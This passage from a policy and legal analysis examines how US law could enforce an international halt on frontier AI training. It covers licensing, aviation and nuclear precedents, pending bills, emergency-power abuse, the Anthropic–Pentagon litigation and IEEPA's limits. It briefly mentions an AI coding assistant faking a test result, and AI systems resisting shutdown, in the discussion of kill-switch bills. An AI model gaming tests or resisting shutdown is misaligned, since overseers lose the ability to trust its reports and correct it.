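Under a licensing law, a company needs a regulator's permission to start a training run above a set compute threshold. To carry out an international halt, the regulator suspends existing licences and stops granting new ones, without the president having to declare a national emergency. Sam Altman proposed a similar system to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, in which a new agency would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences.

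A company applying for a licence would presumably have to state how much computation it planned to use, in which data centres and on whose chips. In the example of the March vote, the regulator would already know about the Texas company's run. It could send the suspension to the company and its chip supplier the same day, and its inspectors would know the site well enough to check that the run had ended. Officials using an emergency power might have to gather this information after issuing the order.

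Supporters also think licensing is fairer to companies, because Congress would settle the grounds for suspension and the right to a hearing well in advance. They add that officials would not have to convince a judge that a vote abroad amounts to a national emergency. Experience with aircraft and nuclear reactors suggests this last advantage is smaller than it sounds.

### How the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX

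A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China's aviation regulator grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the design, said that day it had found no basis for a grounding. It reversed its position on 13 March, when satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two crashes might share a cause. President Trump announced the decision, and the FAA issued an emergency order that barred US airlines from flying the MAX and closed US airspace to it.

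The head of the FAA may issue an order immediately and without notice if he believes an air safety emergency requires immediate action. He must then open a proceeding at once, and anyone with a substantial interest has 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court. US airlines complied straight away. The grounding lasted 20 months, until the FAA approved changes to the aircraft's software, wiring and pilot training in November 2020.

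The FAA had to find an emergency, but it made a technical finding about one type of aircraft, under a statute written for aircraft. Such a finding is much easier to defend in court than a national emergency based on a forecast.

The FAA also left Boeing's design certificate in force and prohibited flights. It can suspend certificates, as it did with the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 for five weeks in 1979, after a crash in Chicago killed 273 people. Normally it must first tell the holder its reasons and hear the reply, and an appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board puts the suspension on hold. The suspension takes effect during the appeal only if the FAA declares an emergency, and the holder can ask the board to review that claim within five days. If Congress copied the ordinary procedure for AI, the training run would continue while the company appealed.

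The grounding also gives reason to doubt that a regulator will be well informed. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

The order stopped airlines from flying the MAX but did not stop Boeing from building it. Boeing continued production for another ten months and had about 400 undelivered aircraft in storage by the time it paused. An AI regulator with power only over the release of models would similarly leave companies free to train them, and an unreleased model, unlike a stored aircraft, can do useful work inside the company that made it.

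### Nuclear shutdowns, and one that failed in court

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because the licence covers the dangerous activity itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it illegal to run a reactor in the United States without a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend a licence with immediate effect if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the operator wilfully broke the rules. The operator can demand a hearing and ask the commission to lift the immediate effect on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The operator can then challenge the final decision in a federal appeals court.

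In March 1987 the commission used this power to shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

The operators at Peach Bottom were at fault, but a halt would suspend companies that had broken no rule. The commission has done this on a smaller scale. In March 1979 it gave five reactors 48 hours to shut down because of an error in the calculations of whether their pipes would survive an earthquake. After the accident at Three Mile Island two weeks later, the commission had other reactors from the same manufacturer shut down for changes and issued no new operating licences for most of a year, but it left the rest of the industry running.

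Germany went further in 2011, when the federal and state governments decided, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, to close the country's seven oldest reactors for three months. The state of Hesse ordered the power company RWE to shut its Biblis plant under a clause of the nuclear law that covers conditions which may endanger life, health or property. RWE complied and sued. In 2013 Hesse's higher administrative court ruled the order unlawful, partly because the ministry had not heard RWE first, and partly because an accident in Japan did not establish the kind of danger at Biblis that the law required. The plant stayed closed because the German parliament had by then passed a law to phase out nuclear power.

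An AI company could make nearly the same argument as RWE: that its own training run is safe, that it has complied with its licence, and that the only change is a decision made in another country. In the United States, it would also have some protection under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies work. An agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before starting proceedings to suspend the licence. The Act makes exceptions for wilful violations and for cases where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. A company that had met every condition would have nothing to correct, so the agency would have to rely on the second exception. A licensing law that allowed suspension only for misconduct or danger might therefore be of little use in a halt. The law would have to list the international activation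 as a separate ground for suspension.

### Proposals in Washington and Sacramento

Nobody in the United States currently needs a licence to train a model. The European Union can restrict a model on its market, but it does not license training either.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 in early June 2026. According to TechRadar's *The Trump White House is ready to regulate AI* (2026), it provides for government agencies to examine frontier models for 30 days before public release. The scheme is voluntary. A general ban on unlicensed training would have required a statute anyway, so Trump's refusal to authorise mandatory licensing in the order mainly shows what the administration wants.

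A week later Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for binding rules modelled on the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. Amodei wanted this power limited to those four risks, with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

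Amodei's proposal covers deployment and would leave companies free to train. He concedes that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, which would call for stricter rules, but he does not want to write those rules yet, and a halt would depend mainly on them.

Two days after the essay, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic by letter. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the letter "standardless" and noted that it was hardly the process Amodei had asked for. He leaves open whether the United States should license frontier AI, but argues that if the government is going to switch models on and off as national-security assets, Congress should give it a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process.

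Congress has had at least one bill along these lines since September 2025, when the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed that the Energy Department test the most powerful models. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) gives a minimum fine of $1 million a day for non-compliance. The bill went to a Senate committee the day he introduced it, and LegisLetter records no later action.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, is far more drastic. It would permanently ban AI that outperforms people in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause other advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would begin at once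 and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would require companies to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies.

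The charter is in effect a licence, and it would cover training. But a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, or end it sooner by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules. Other countries' actions would neither start nor end it. The bill would direct the department to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence, and Casar told reporters that some people, including in the industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause before such an agreement exists. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

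California may move first. On 18 November Governor Newsom announced recommendations for mandatory safety standards. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for corporate risk managers, lists the main ones:

- baseline standards set by the state;
- independent testing at every stage, including training;
- authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
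- power to cap recursive self-improvement.

Testers present during training would give the state much of the information that a licensing agency collects, and a cap on self-improvement could stop some development before a model is released, although none of these measures is a licence. The governor-elect has said he will start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. Bureau of AI complains that the summaries do not define an emergency. It says the same of the SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal outlined a day later that includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". A vote by other governments would not obviously qualify under either proposal. California would also face a dispute about how far it can control a training run in a Texas data centre, even if the developer has its headquarters in San Francisco.

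### The cost of having a licensing agency

Unlike a dormant statute, a licensing law requires companies to apply, report and wait every year, even if no halt ever happens. Much of that work can be wasted. Amodei writes that when Anthropic sets itself a rigid list of safety requirements, those that matter very little can take 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can rewrite its own policy in a few weeks, but Congress seldom amends a law that quickly.

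Licensing could also cause long delays. Amodei complains in the same essay that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. If a training licence took even six months, the agency would be slowing AI development without any international decision to do so. Some people who want a halt would welcome the delay, and companies would fight the law partly because of it.

Another objection to licensing is regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms come to control the agency that regulates them. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposal to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for cheap generics. Amodei replied to such charges in August. According to Fortune (2026), he said it was a false choice between regulation that supposedly concentrates power and open models that spread AI widely.

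The generic-drug comparison seems weak for a licence that applies only to the largest training runs, because a company that can pay for one can also afford lawyers. The comparison is stronger for companies that publish their models' parameters. A regulator cannot reverse such a release, so it would have reason to be stricter with these companies beforehand, which would benefit rivals that keep their parameters private.

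For a halt, the more serious form of capture is an agency that will not suspend any licence. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after China, the European Union, Britain and Canada had done so. The US health secretary can suspend a drug's approval at once if the drug poses an "imminent hazard to the public health", but the only well-known use of that power is against the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. Regulators spend most of their time helping an industry operate safely, and an agency that suspended every licence would have little left to regulate. Its staff would know the companies well, which would help them enforce a halt but might make them reluctant to begin one.

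Creating the agency would take time as well. Congress would have to pass the law and fund the agency, which would then have to hire people who could earn much more at AI companies. Federal rules often take a year or more to write, because agencies must publish a draft and consider the public's comments. If countries voted for a halt next spring, no licensing system would be ready.

### Licensing and emergency powers compared

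The table assumes that Congress has already created the agency, and that judges accept that an emergency statute covers training. Both are large assumptions.

| | Suspending licences | Using an emergency power |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years to set up, then perhaps a day to suspend | Available now; perhaps a day to declare and order |
| Durability | Lasts as long as the licensing law allows, with a permanent staff to enforce it | The president must renew the emergency every year and may lose money or support in Congress |
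| Review | A hearing at the agency, then usually an appeals court, on grounds set in advance | A lawsuit at once, mainly over whether an old statute covers training at all |
| Information | Licence files, inspectors and test results, though much of it comes from the companies | Whatever officials already have or can demand after the order |

Emergency powers are better than licensing only in how soon they are available. That advantage is probably decisive for a halt that begins next year, but the criteria in the other three rows seem more important if the halt has to last ten years.

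Congress could also write the halt into the licensing law. Every licence would carry a condition that suspends it once the secretary of state certifies that the parties to the agreement have activated a halt. The company would accept the condition when it applied, so it could hardly say later that it had no warning. The law should probably state that the regulator "shall" suspend licences, because an agency that "may" suspend them can delay, as the FAA did. It should also keep the suspension in force during an appeal and limit the hearing to a few questions, such as whether the run is above the threshold.

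Whaling offers a precedent. The Whaling Convention Act of 1949 requires American whalers to have a licence and makes it illegal to break the rules of the International Whaling Commission, a treaty body, although the US government can object to a new rule. In 1982 the commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect a few years later and is one of the closest historical examples of an international halt on an industry. American companies had already given up commercial whaling before the vote, so the moratorium didn't test whether the law could stop a working business.

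A licensing law with a halt condition is in effect a dormant statute with an agency to administer it. People who want the list of companies and the inspectors, but not years of approvals, could ask for a licence that the regulator grants automatically to anyone who registers a run and accepts the halt condition. This would not make ordinary training safer, but companies would have less reason to lobby against it.

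## The case against giving governments the power to halt AI

Emergency powers, dormant statutes and licensing laws all let an official stop a company's work. Some people think no law should give officials that power. They fear that a president would use it against his enemies, that a nervous official would shut down something important by mistake, or that a country would stop while its rivals continued.

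### A power that fits in a threat

A halt power would apply to perhaps half a dozen American companies, so an official could easily aim it at one of them. The threat of a halt might be enough to make a company give in to the government in a contract dispute, before any order was issued or any judge heard about it. A government could also halt private companies while continuing its own military projects, and end up with the strongest AI in the country.

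Conservatives made a version of this argument when a Democrat was president. In The Hill's *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent* (2023), Thomas Kimbrell and James Czerniawski of the advocacy network Americans for Prosperity objected to President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on their work. Congress had passed the Act to prevent wartime shortages, and Biden had already used it in 2022 for a shortage of baby formula. Kimbrell and Czerniawski warned that treating AI as an emergency creates "a never-ending crisis" in which the president takes over economic powers that belong to Congress. They wrote that Congress should legislate if AI needs broad oversight. A dormant statute would meet that part of their complaint, but they also thought heavy regulation would hold American developers back.

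### Emergencies that outlast their causes

About fifty national emergencies are in force in the United States, and around twenty of them are more than ten years old. President Carter declared the oldest on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year since. President George W. Bush declared another in August 2001 because Congress had let the export-control statute expire. Presidents kept renewing that emergency even after Congress passed a permanent replacement for the statute in 2018.

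The age of these emergencies suggests that annual renewal is a weak check. It does not prove abuse, because most of them support sanctions on foreign governments, armed groups or criminals, and Congress seems content with them. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, Congress could originally end an emergency by its own vote. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not overrule the executive in this way, so Congress now needs the president's signature or two thirds of both chambers. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. Both chambers voted twice that year to end it, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. Under a sunset clause, the power would instead lapse unless Congress acted to keep it.

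Egypt's experience was far worse. Its government declared a state of emergency after Islamist militants assassinated President Anwar Sadat in October 1981, and executed the assassins the following spring. Sadat's successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept the emergency in force throughout his nearly thirty-year presidency. Police could hold people without charge, and special courts tried civilians with no right of appeal. The generals who took over in 2011 kept the emergency in force until it lapsed in May 2012.

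Egypt's parliament was unlikely ever to refuse a renewal, but France's could have refused and instead voted six times to extend the state of emergency that followed the Paris attacks of November 2015. Within two weeks of the attacks, officials used the emergency powers to put climate activists under house arrest before a UN conference. The emergency ended in November 2017, after parliament wrote milder versions of the main powers into ordinary law.

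### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The best American evidence for opponents of a halt power comes from a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic in early 2026. The department used Anthropic's Claude models on terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and the company refused to drop those two limits.

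The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats were contradictory because they treated Anthropic as both a danger to the military and essential to it.

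In a social media post on 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The four-page memorandum justifying the designation is dated three days later.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, one from 2010 and one from 2018, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures within a month. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the government should have given the company a hearing first, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". By then, government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any comparable model. The day after Hegseth signed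 the formal designation, one of his under secretaries had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took the opposite view of the 2018 statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

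The rulings differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or "subvert" a system, while the 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" one. The majority in Washington held that manipulation required no bad motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, quotes the majority as looking at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as had 149 former judges, retired military officers, the American Civil Liberties Union,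 the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant it. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, and Lin's ruling against the wider boycott stands.

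None of this stopped Anthropic from training models. But the company told Lin that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and officials imposed them under statutes that Congress had written for a different purpose. The litigation also matters for the AI Kill Switch Act because that bill would send companies' appeals to the D.C. Circuit. If its judges again weighed one company's financial losses against national security, most halt orders would survive, whether the government was honouring an agreement or punishing a critic.

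### Shutdowns by mistake

Most of the recent writing about mistaken shutdowns responds to the AI Kill Switch Act and similar proposals. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. The Act's wording partly supports them. One of its triggers is a system that pursues a goal its developer did not intend, which, read literally, might include a coding assistant that fakes a test result.

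The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), written by lawyers and technologists, argues that a kill switch would not fix the problem that worries its supporters and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. It favors rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead. According to CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, banks, power grids and water systems are starting to depend on AI agents, and if a developer must always be able to turn those agents off remotely, an attacker who gains control of the mechanism could turn them off too.

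CyberScoop compares a government kill switch for AI to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the National Security Agency developed in 1993. Researchers found a serious flaw in that access within a year. CyberScoop concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since a kill switch puts services at risk rather than secrets. It adds that foreign governments would hesitate to run American AI agents if Washington could order them switched off.

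An official with the power to halt AI could use it in response to a false alarm. In November, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN within days of one another, and many people suspected an attack. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said an investigation had found no cyberattack or coordinated foreign operation (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). If the power had been loosely worded, an official might have shut down AI systems before that investigation finished. Even a correct decision can affect more people than intended. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic was aimed at foreigners, but everyone lost access to two models because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality.

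These are good arguments against a badly drafted power over models in use, but they are much weaker against a halt on training, which turns off nothing that a bank or hospital relies on. A company that stops a run by mistake loses some time and pays for idle chips, but it can resume from its last checkpoint. The official's judgment is also easier, because counting governments' votes is simpler than deciding whether a model has gone rogue. The danger of disrupting essential services returns if officials enforce the halt by cutting power to a shared data centre, or if the agreement also covers the use of existing models.

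Bill Gates told NBC that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, so the debate over kill switches mostly shows how little some participants know about the technology. He would prefer mandatory monitoring. He is right about training runs, which engineers can simply end, but officials lack the authority to make them do so.

### Stopping alone

The third worry is that a country might halt AI on its own. Having a statute, inspectors and a list of large training runs makes it much easier for a government to stop its companies. After a frightening incident, voters might then demand an immediate halt, without waiting for an international agreement. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused. Foreign rivals would carry on, and the country that stopped might never recover its lead.

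President Trump made the simplest version of this argument in September, when he dismissed calls for new guardrails as part of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said he did not want America to give up its edge over China, according to WPLG's *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). The problem looks different from Britain, which has far less frontier training to stop. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). The quotation in Hale's title expresses the fear that a country that shuts down its own AI will still have to live with whatever American companies build.

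Biological weapons are a partial precedent for one country stopping before others do. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States lost little by stopping first, since Nixon's advisers thought the weapons had limited military use, but a country that halted frontier AI first could not expect the same.

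A statute that takes effect only after an international vote answers much of this objection, because officials could not use it until other governments had agreed to stop too. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has no such condition, so the objection applies to it in full. But Congress could later remove the condition from a dormant statute, and a country acting alone could use the inspectors and the list of runs just as well. A vote also does not guarantee that other governments will stop their companies, as the Soviet programme shows.

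Refusing to pass a law also has a strategic drawback. If a country planned to legislate only after signing an agreement, its partners would have to trust its legislature to pass the law.

### How well the replies hold up

Supporters of a halt law point out that officials interfered with AI companies in 2026 without one. The June order and the supply chain designation both relied on older statutes. President Trump seems to think he already has enough power. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he said in September that we "always have something to stop them".

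The events of 2026 support this reply better than any other. Defeating a halt law will not protect companies from a hostile president. But both actions that year restricted who could use a company's products without stopping a training run, so the lack of a halt law may still be protecting training to some extent.

History gives mixed support to another reply, that a narrow statute would displace broader, improvised powers. Judges take notice when Congress has set limits, and the narrower wording of the 2010 procurement law helped Anthropic win in California. But a president can ignore such limits for years. In 1978 Congress made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" for electronic surveillance inside the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised wiretaps outside that system. The public learned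 of the programme only in 2005, and Bush did not put it under the surveillance court until 2007.

An AI halt would be harder to hide than a wiretap, so a company could sue on the first day. It therefore seems reasonable to argue that a halt statute would limit officials' power, provided it says they may stop training only under that law. Without that provision, Congress would probably just be adding to the powers officials already have.

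A treaty-linked trigger, which supporters say prevents a president from acting alone, restricts only the statute that contains it, and a president can often use another statute. For example, the United Nations Participation Act authorizes sanctions only when the Security Council has called for them, but presidents have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act dozens of times to impose sanctions that the Council had not called for.

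An international trigger would probably do more to prevent favouritism. A halt on every training run above a published threshold is a poor way to punish one company, because it stops the company's competitors too. An official could still exempt friends or inspect critics more often, so the drafters would have to limit exemptions as tightly as the halt itself.

### Washington since the November elections

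Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Neither President Trump nor Vice President JD Vance appears to have said since the election whether officials should be able to halt AI development. In his closest remark, which was about the outages, Vance told Fox News that "We don't see a crisis coming down" but that the government had to be ready for anything, according to Giella.

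Trump's known views date from before the vote, and they are hostile to an international halt in particular. Datoc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* that on 22 September he rejected "globalist" control of AI and promised to keep racing for global leadership. He had also said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

Ted Lieu is still the clearest supporter in Congress, and has argued that the federal government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". The SAFE AI Act, which has its own emergency power, also dates from after the elections. Some Republicans want shutdown mechanisms too. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require developers to build them, but the Senate blocked it in September.

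All of these members are talking about AI systems that malfunction. Sanders and Casar have gone further and proposed pausing development itself, but no leading member of either party seems to have endorsed a power to halt training on the grounds that other governments have voted for a halt. While Trump is president, a law granting that power would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

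## Whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act reaches training inside the United States

President Trump is unlikely to sign a new halt law, so a halt that began before 2029 would probably have to rely on an older statute. Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). By 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI, it was the sole or main legal basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order under IEEPA can go to prison for up to 20 years. But Congress wrote the act for dealings with foreigners, and a training run in Texas may not involve any foreigners.

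### The threat and the declaration

A president can use IEEPA only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the source of the threat must lie at least in substantial part outside the United States. Government lawyers could argue that the danger is a worldwide race to build more powerful AI, that foreign developers make up a substantial part of it, and that the international vote confirms this. Judges have rarely questioned a president's view that an emergency exists. In the tariff litigation, the government told the Supreme Court that judges could not review the emergency declaration.

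The president must also use the powers to "deal with" the threat he has declared, a requirement that may be harder to satisfy. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade ruled that tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China did not deal with drug smuggling because they only pressured those governments to act. The higher courts struck the tariffs down for a different reason, so the question remains open. A company could make a similar argument against a halt order meant to keep other countries in an agreement. The government could reply that the company's run is dangerous in itself, but emphasizing that danger would make the threat look more domestic.

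The declaration must comply with the National Emergencies Act, and the president must give notice of each yearly renewal in the 90 days before the anniversary. IEEPA also requires the president to consult Congress beforehand where possible, and to report which foreign countries the measures target and why. If the only measure were an order to a company in Texas, officials would have trouble naming a target country and explaining why it was targeted.

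### What the president may then do

The Act's main list of powers is in section 1702 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. Justice Elena Kagan counted nine verbs in it, such as "regulate", "prevent" and "prohibit", and eleven kinds of dealing, such as "acquisition", "transfer" and "use", which combine to make 99 possible actions. Prohibiting the use of a computer chip is one of them, so the listed actions are broad enough to include stopping a training run.

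All 99 actions, however, apply only to "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Because of this foreign-interest requirement, the president can give orders to Americans under IEEPA, but only about such property.

Congress had seen how presidents used an earlier law that lacked such a limit. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 originally exempted transactions wholly within the United States, but Congress removed the exemption in 1933, when it approved President Roosevelt's closure of the banks. The House Committee on International Relations' *Trading With the Enemy Act* (1977) gives examples of what followed. In 1941 Roosevelt used the law to restrict consumer credit, on the theory that a shop selling durable goods on credit was a banking institution. In 1968 President Johnson used it to limit American companies' investments abroad, relying on an emergency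 that President Truman had declared in 1950 over the Korean War. The committee concluded that the provision had become "essentially an unlimited grant of authority".

Congress made IEEPA narrower than the Trading with the Enemy Act, which it succeeded in peacetime, when it passed *Public Law 95-223* (1977). The House Committee on International Relations listed four wartime powers that it had left out of the new Act, including the power to regulate "purely domestic" transactions. The committee thought such authority belonged in other legislation. In 1984 the Supreme Court repeated the list in a case about travel to Cuba.

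The power Congress removed in 1977 mainly covered banking, credit and gold. Even before then, the law's clause on other property required a foreign interest. An order to stop computing at an American laboratory would therefore go beyond anything the old text plainly allowed.

### A company training on its own servers

Suppose an American company owns its data centre and chips, has only American shareholders and employees, and borrows from nobody. No foreigner has an interest in any of the property, so an order under IEEPA to stop its training run should fail.

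Most leading developers have some foreign tie. SoftBank of Japan, for example, has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI. Government lawyers would look for such a tie and ask how much of the company's activity it brings under the Act.

| Foreign tie | What the foreigner holds | What an order could probably reach | Would the run stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | Shares | The shares, dividends and any new investment | Only if shares count as an interest in the company's chips |
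| Lender with the chips as collateral | The loan and a claim on the chips | The loan, and arguably any use of the chips | Perhaps, until the company repays or finds an American lender |
| Customer | A contract for a service | Sales to that customer | No |
| Chipmaker | Usually nothing once the company has paid | Future deliveries | No, if the chips are already installed |
| Engineer with a foreign passport | Wages and an employment contract | The engineer's pay and employment | Only if nobody else can do the work |

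The shareholder theory matters most because it would cover so many companies. Its supporters can point to the words "any interest", which Treasury regulations define to include indirect interests of any kind. They can also cite *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), in which a federal appeals court in Chicago refused to unfreeze the assets of an Islamic charity incorporated in Illinois. The charity legally owned its money, but the court held that a foreigner's beneficial interest could be enough to allow a freeze. Supporters can argue that an AI company's chips are similar, because its foreign investors also hope to benefit from them.

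I would expect judges to resist the comparison, however.

American company law treats shareholders as owning their shares, not the company's equipment, whereas a charity holds its money for the people it helps. When the Treasury freezes the property of sanctioned people, it automatically extends the freeze to a company only if they own at least half of it. If a single foreign-owned share were enough to bring a company under the Act, the president could regulate almost every listed company in the country, which is the kind of power Congress tried to end in 1977.

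Government lawyers have acknowledged that the property requirement limits the president's power under IEEPA. During the Iran hostage crisis, the attorney general asked whether the president could use the act to stop Americans' lawsuits against Iran. The Department of Justice's *Presidential Power to Regulate Domestic Litigation Involving Iranian Assets* (1980) concluded that the president could stop claims on Iranian property, and suggested that even an unpaid debt might count as a property interest. But it found no power where there was no property interest, and doubted that the president could block a simple injury claim. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the text of IEEPA did not authorise the president to suspend claims against Iran.

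A foreign lender's claim on the chips is a stronger basis for an order, because commercial law already treats collateral as property in which the lender has an interest. But a halt has to cover every training run above the threshold, and an order on this basis would stop a company that had borrowed from a Japanese bank but not one that had borrowed from an American bank.

### Cloud customers and imported chips

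IEEPA fits much better when a foreign developer rents American computing power. The developer's contract is a form of property, and the president can prohibit the deal. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

President Biden used IEEPA more cautiously for the cloud-customer checks in his 2023 executive order. A rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have made American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities, including those of customers who came through resellers. The Institute for Law & AI explains that providers would also have had to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a model useful for cyberattacks. In a halt, officials could go further and ban the rental of large clusters to foreigners, so that a developer stopped by its own government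 could not move its training run to the United States.

The Act also covers chip imports, because section 1702 names "importation" and most of the best AI chips come from Taiwan. An import ban would not affect a training run on chips already in the country, but it would make later and larger runs harder. It would also cut off everyone else who needs the same chips.

An existing emergency gives the government some of this authority. In May 2019 President Trump issued Executive Order 13873, which restricts dealings in information and communications technology from foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department can forbid such a deal if it poses an undue risk of sabotage or a threat to national security (Massey 2025, *AI Foundation Models and National Security*). The department's list of adversaries includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In 2024 it used these powers to ban US sales of antivirus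 software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

Officials could therefore use the order to keep Chinese chips or software out of an American training run, but not against a company that uses Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, which is not on the list. The Harvard Law Review also considers the order a poor basis for restricting foreigners' access to American models, because it is meant to control what comes into the country.

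Drafters could model a compute threshold on the Treasury's rules under Executive Order 14105, which President Biden issued under IEEPA in 2023. Those rules forbid certain American investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. But the rules govern money going to China, and Massey points out that AI investment within the United States, with no foreign party, is not covered.

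### The exemption for information

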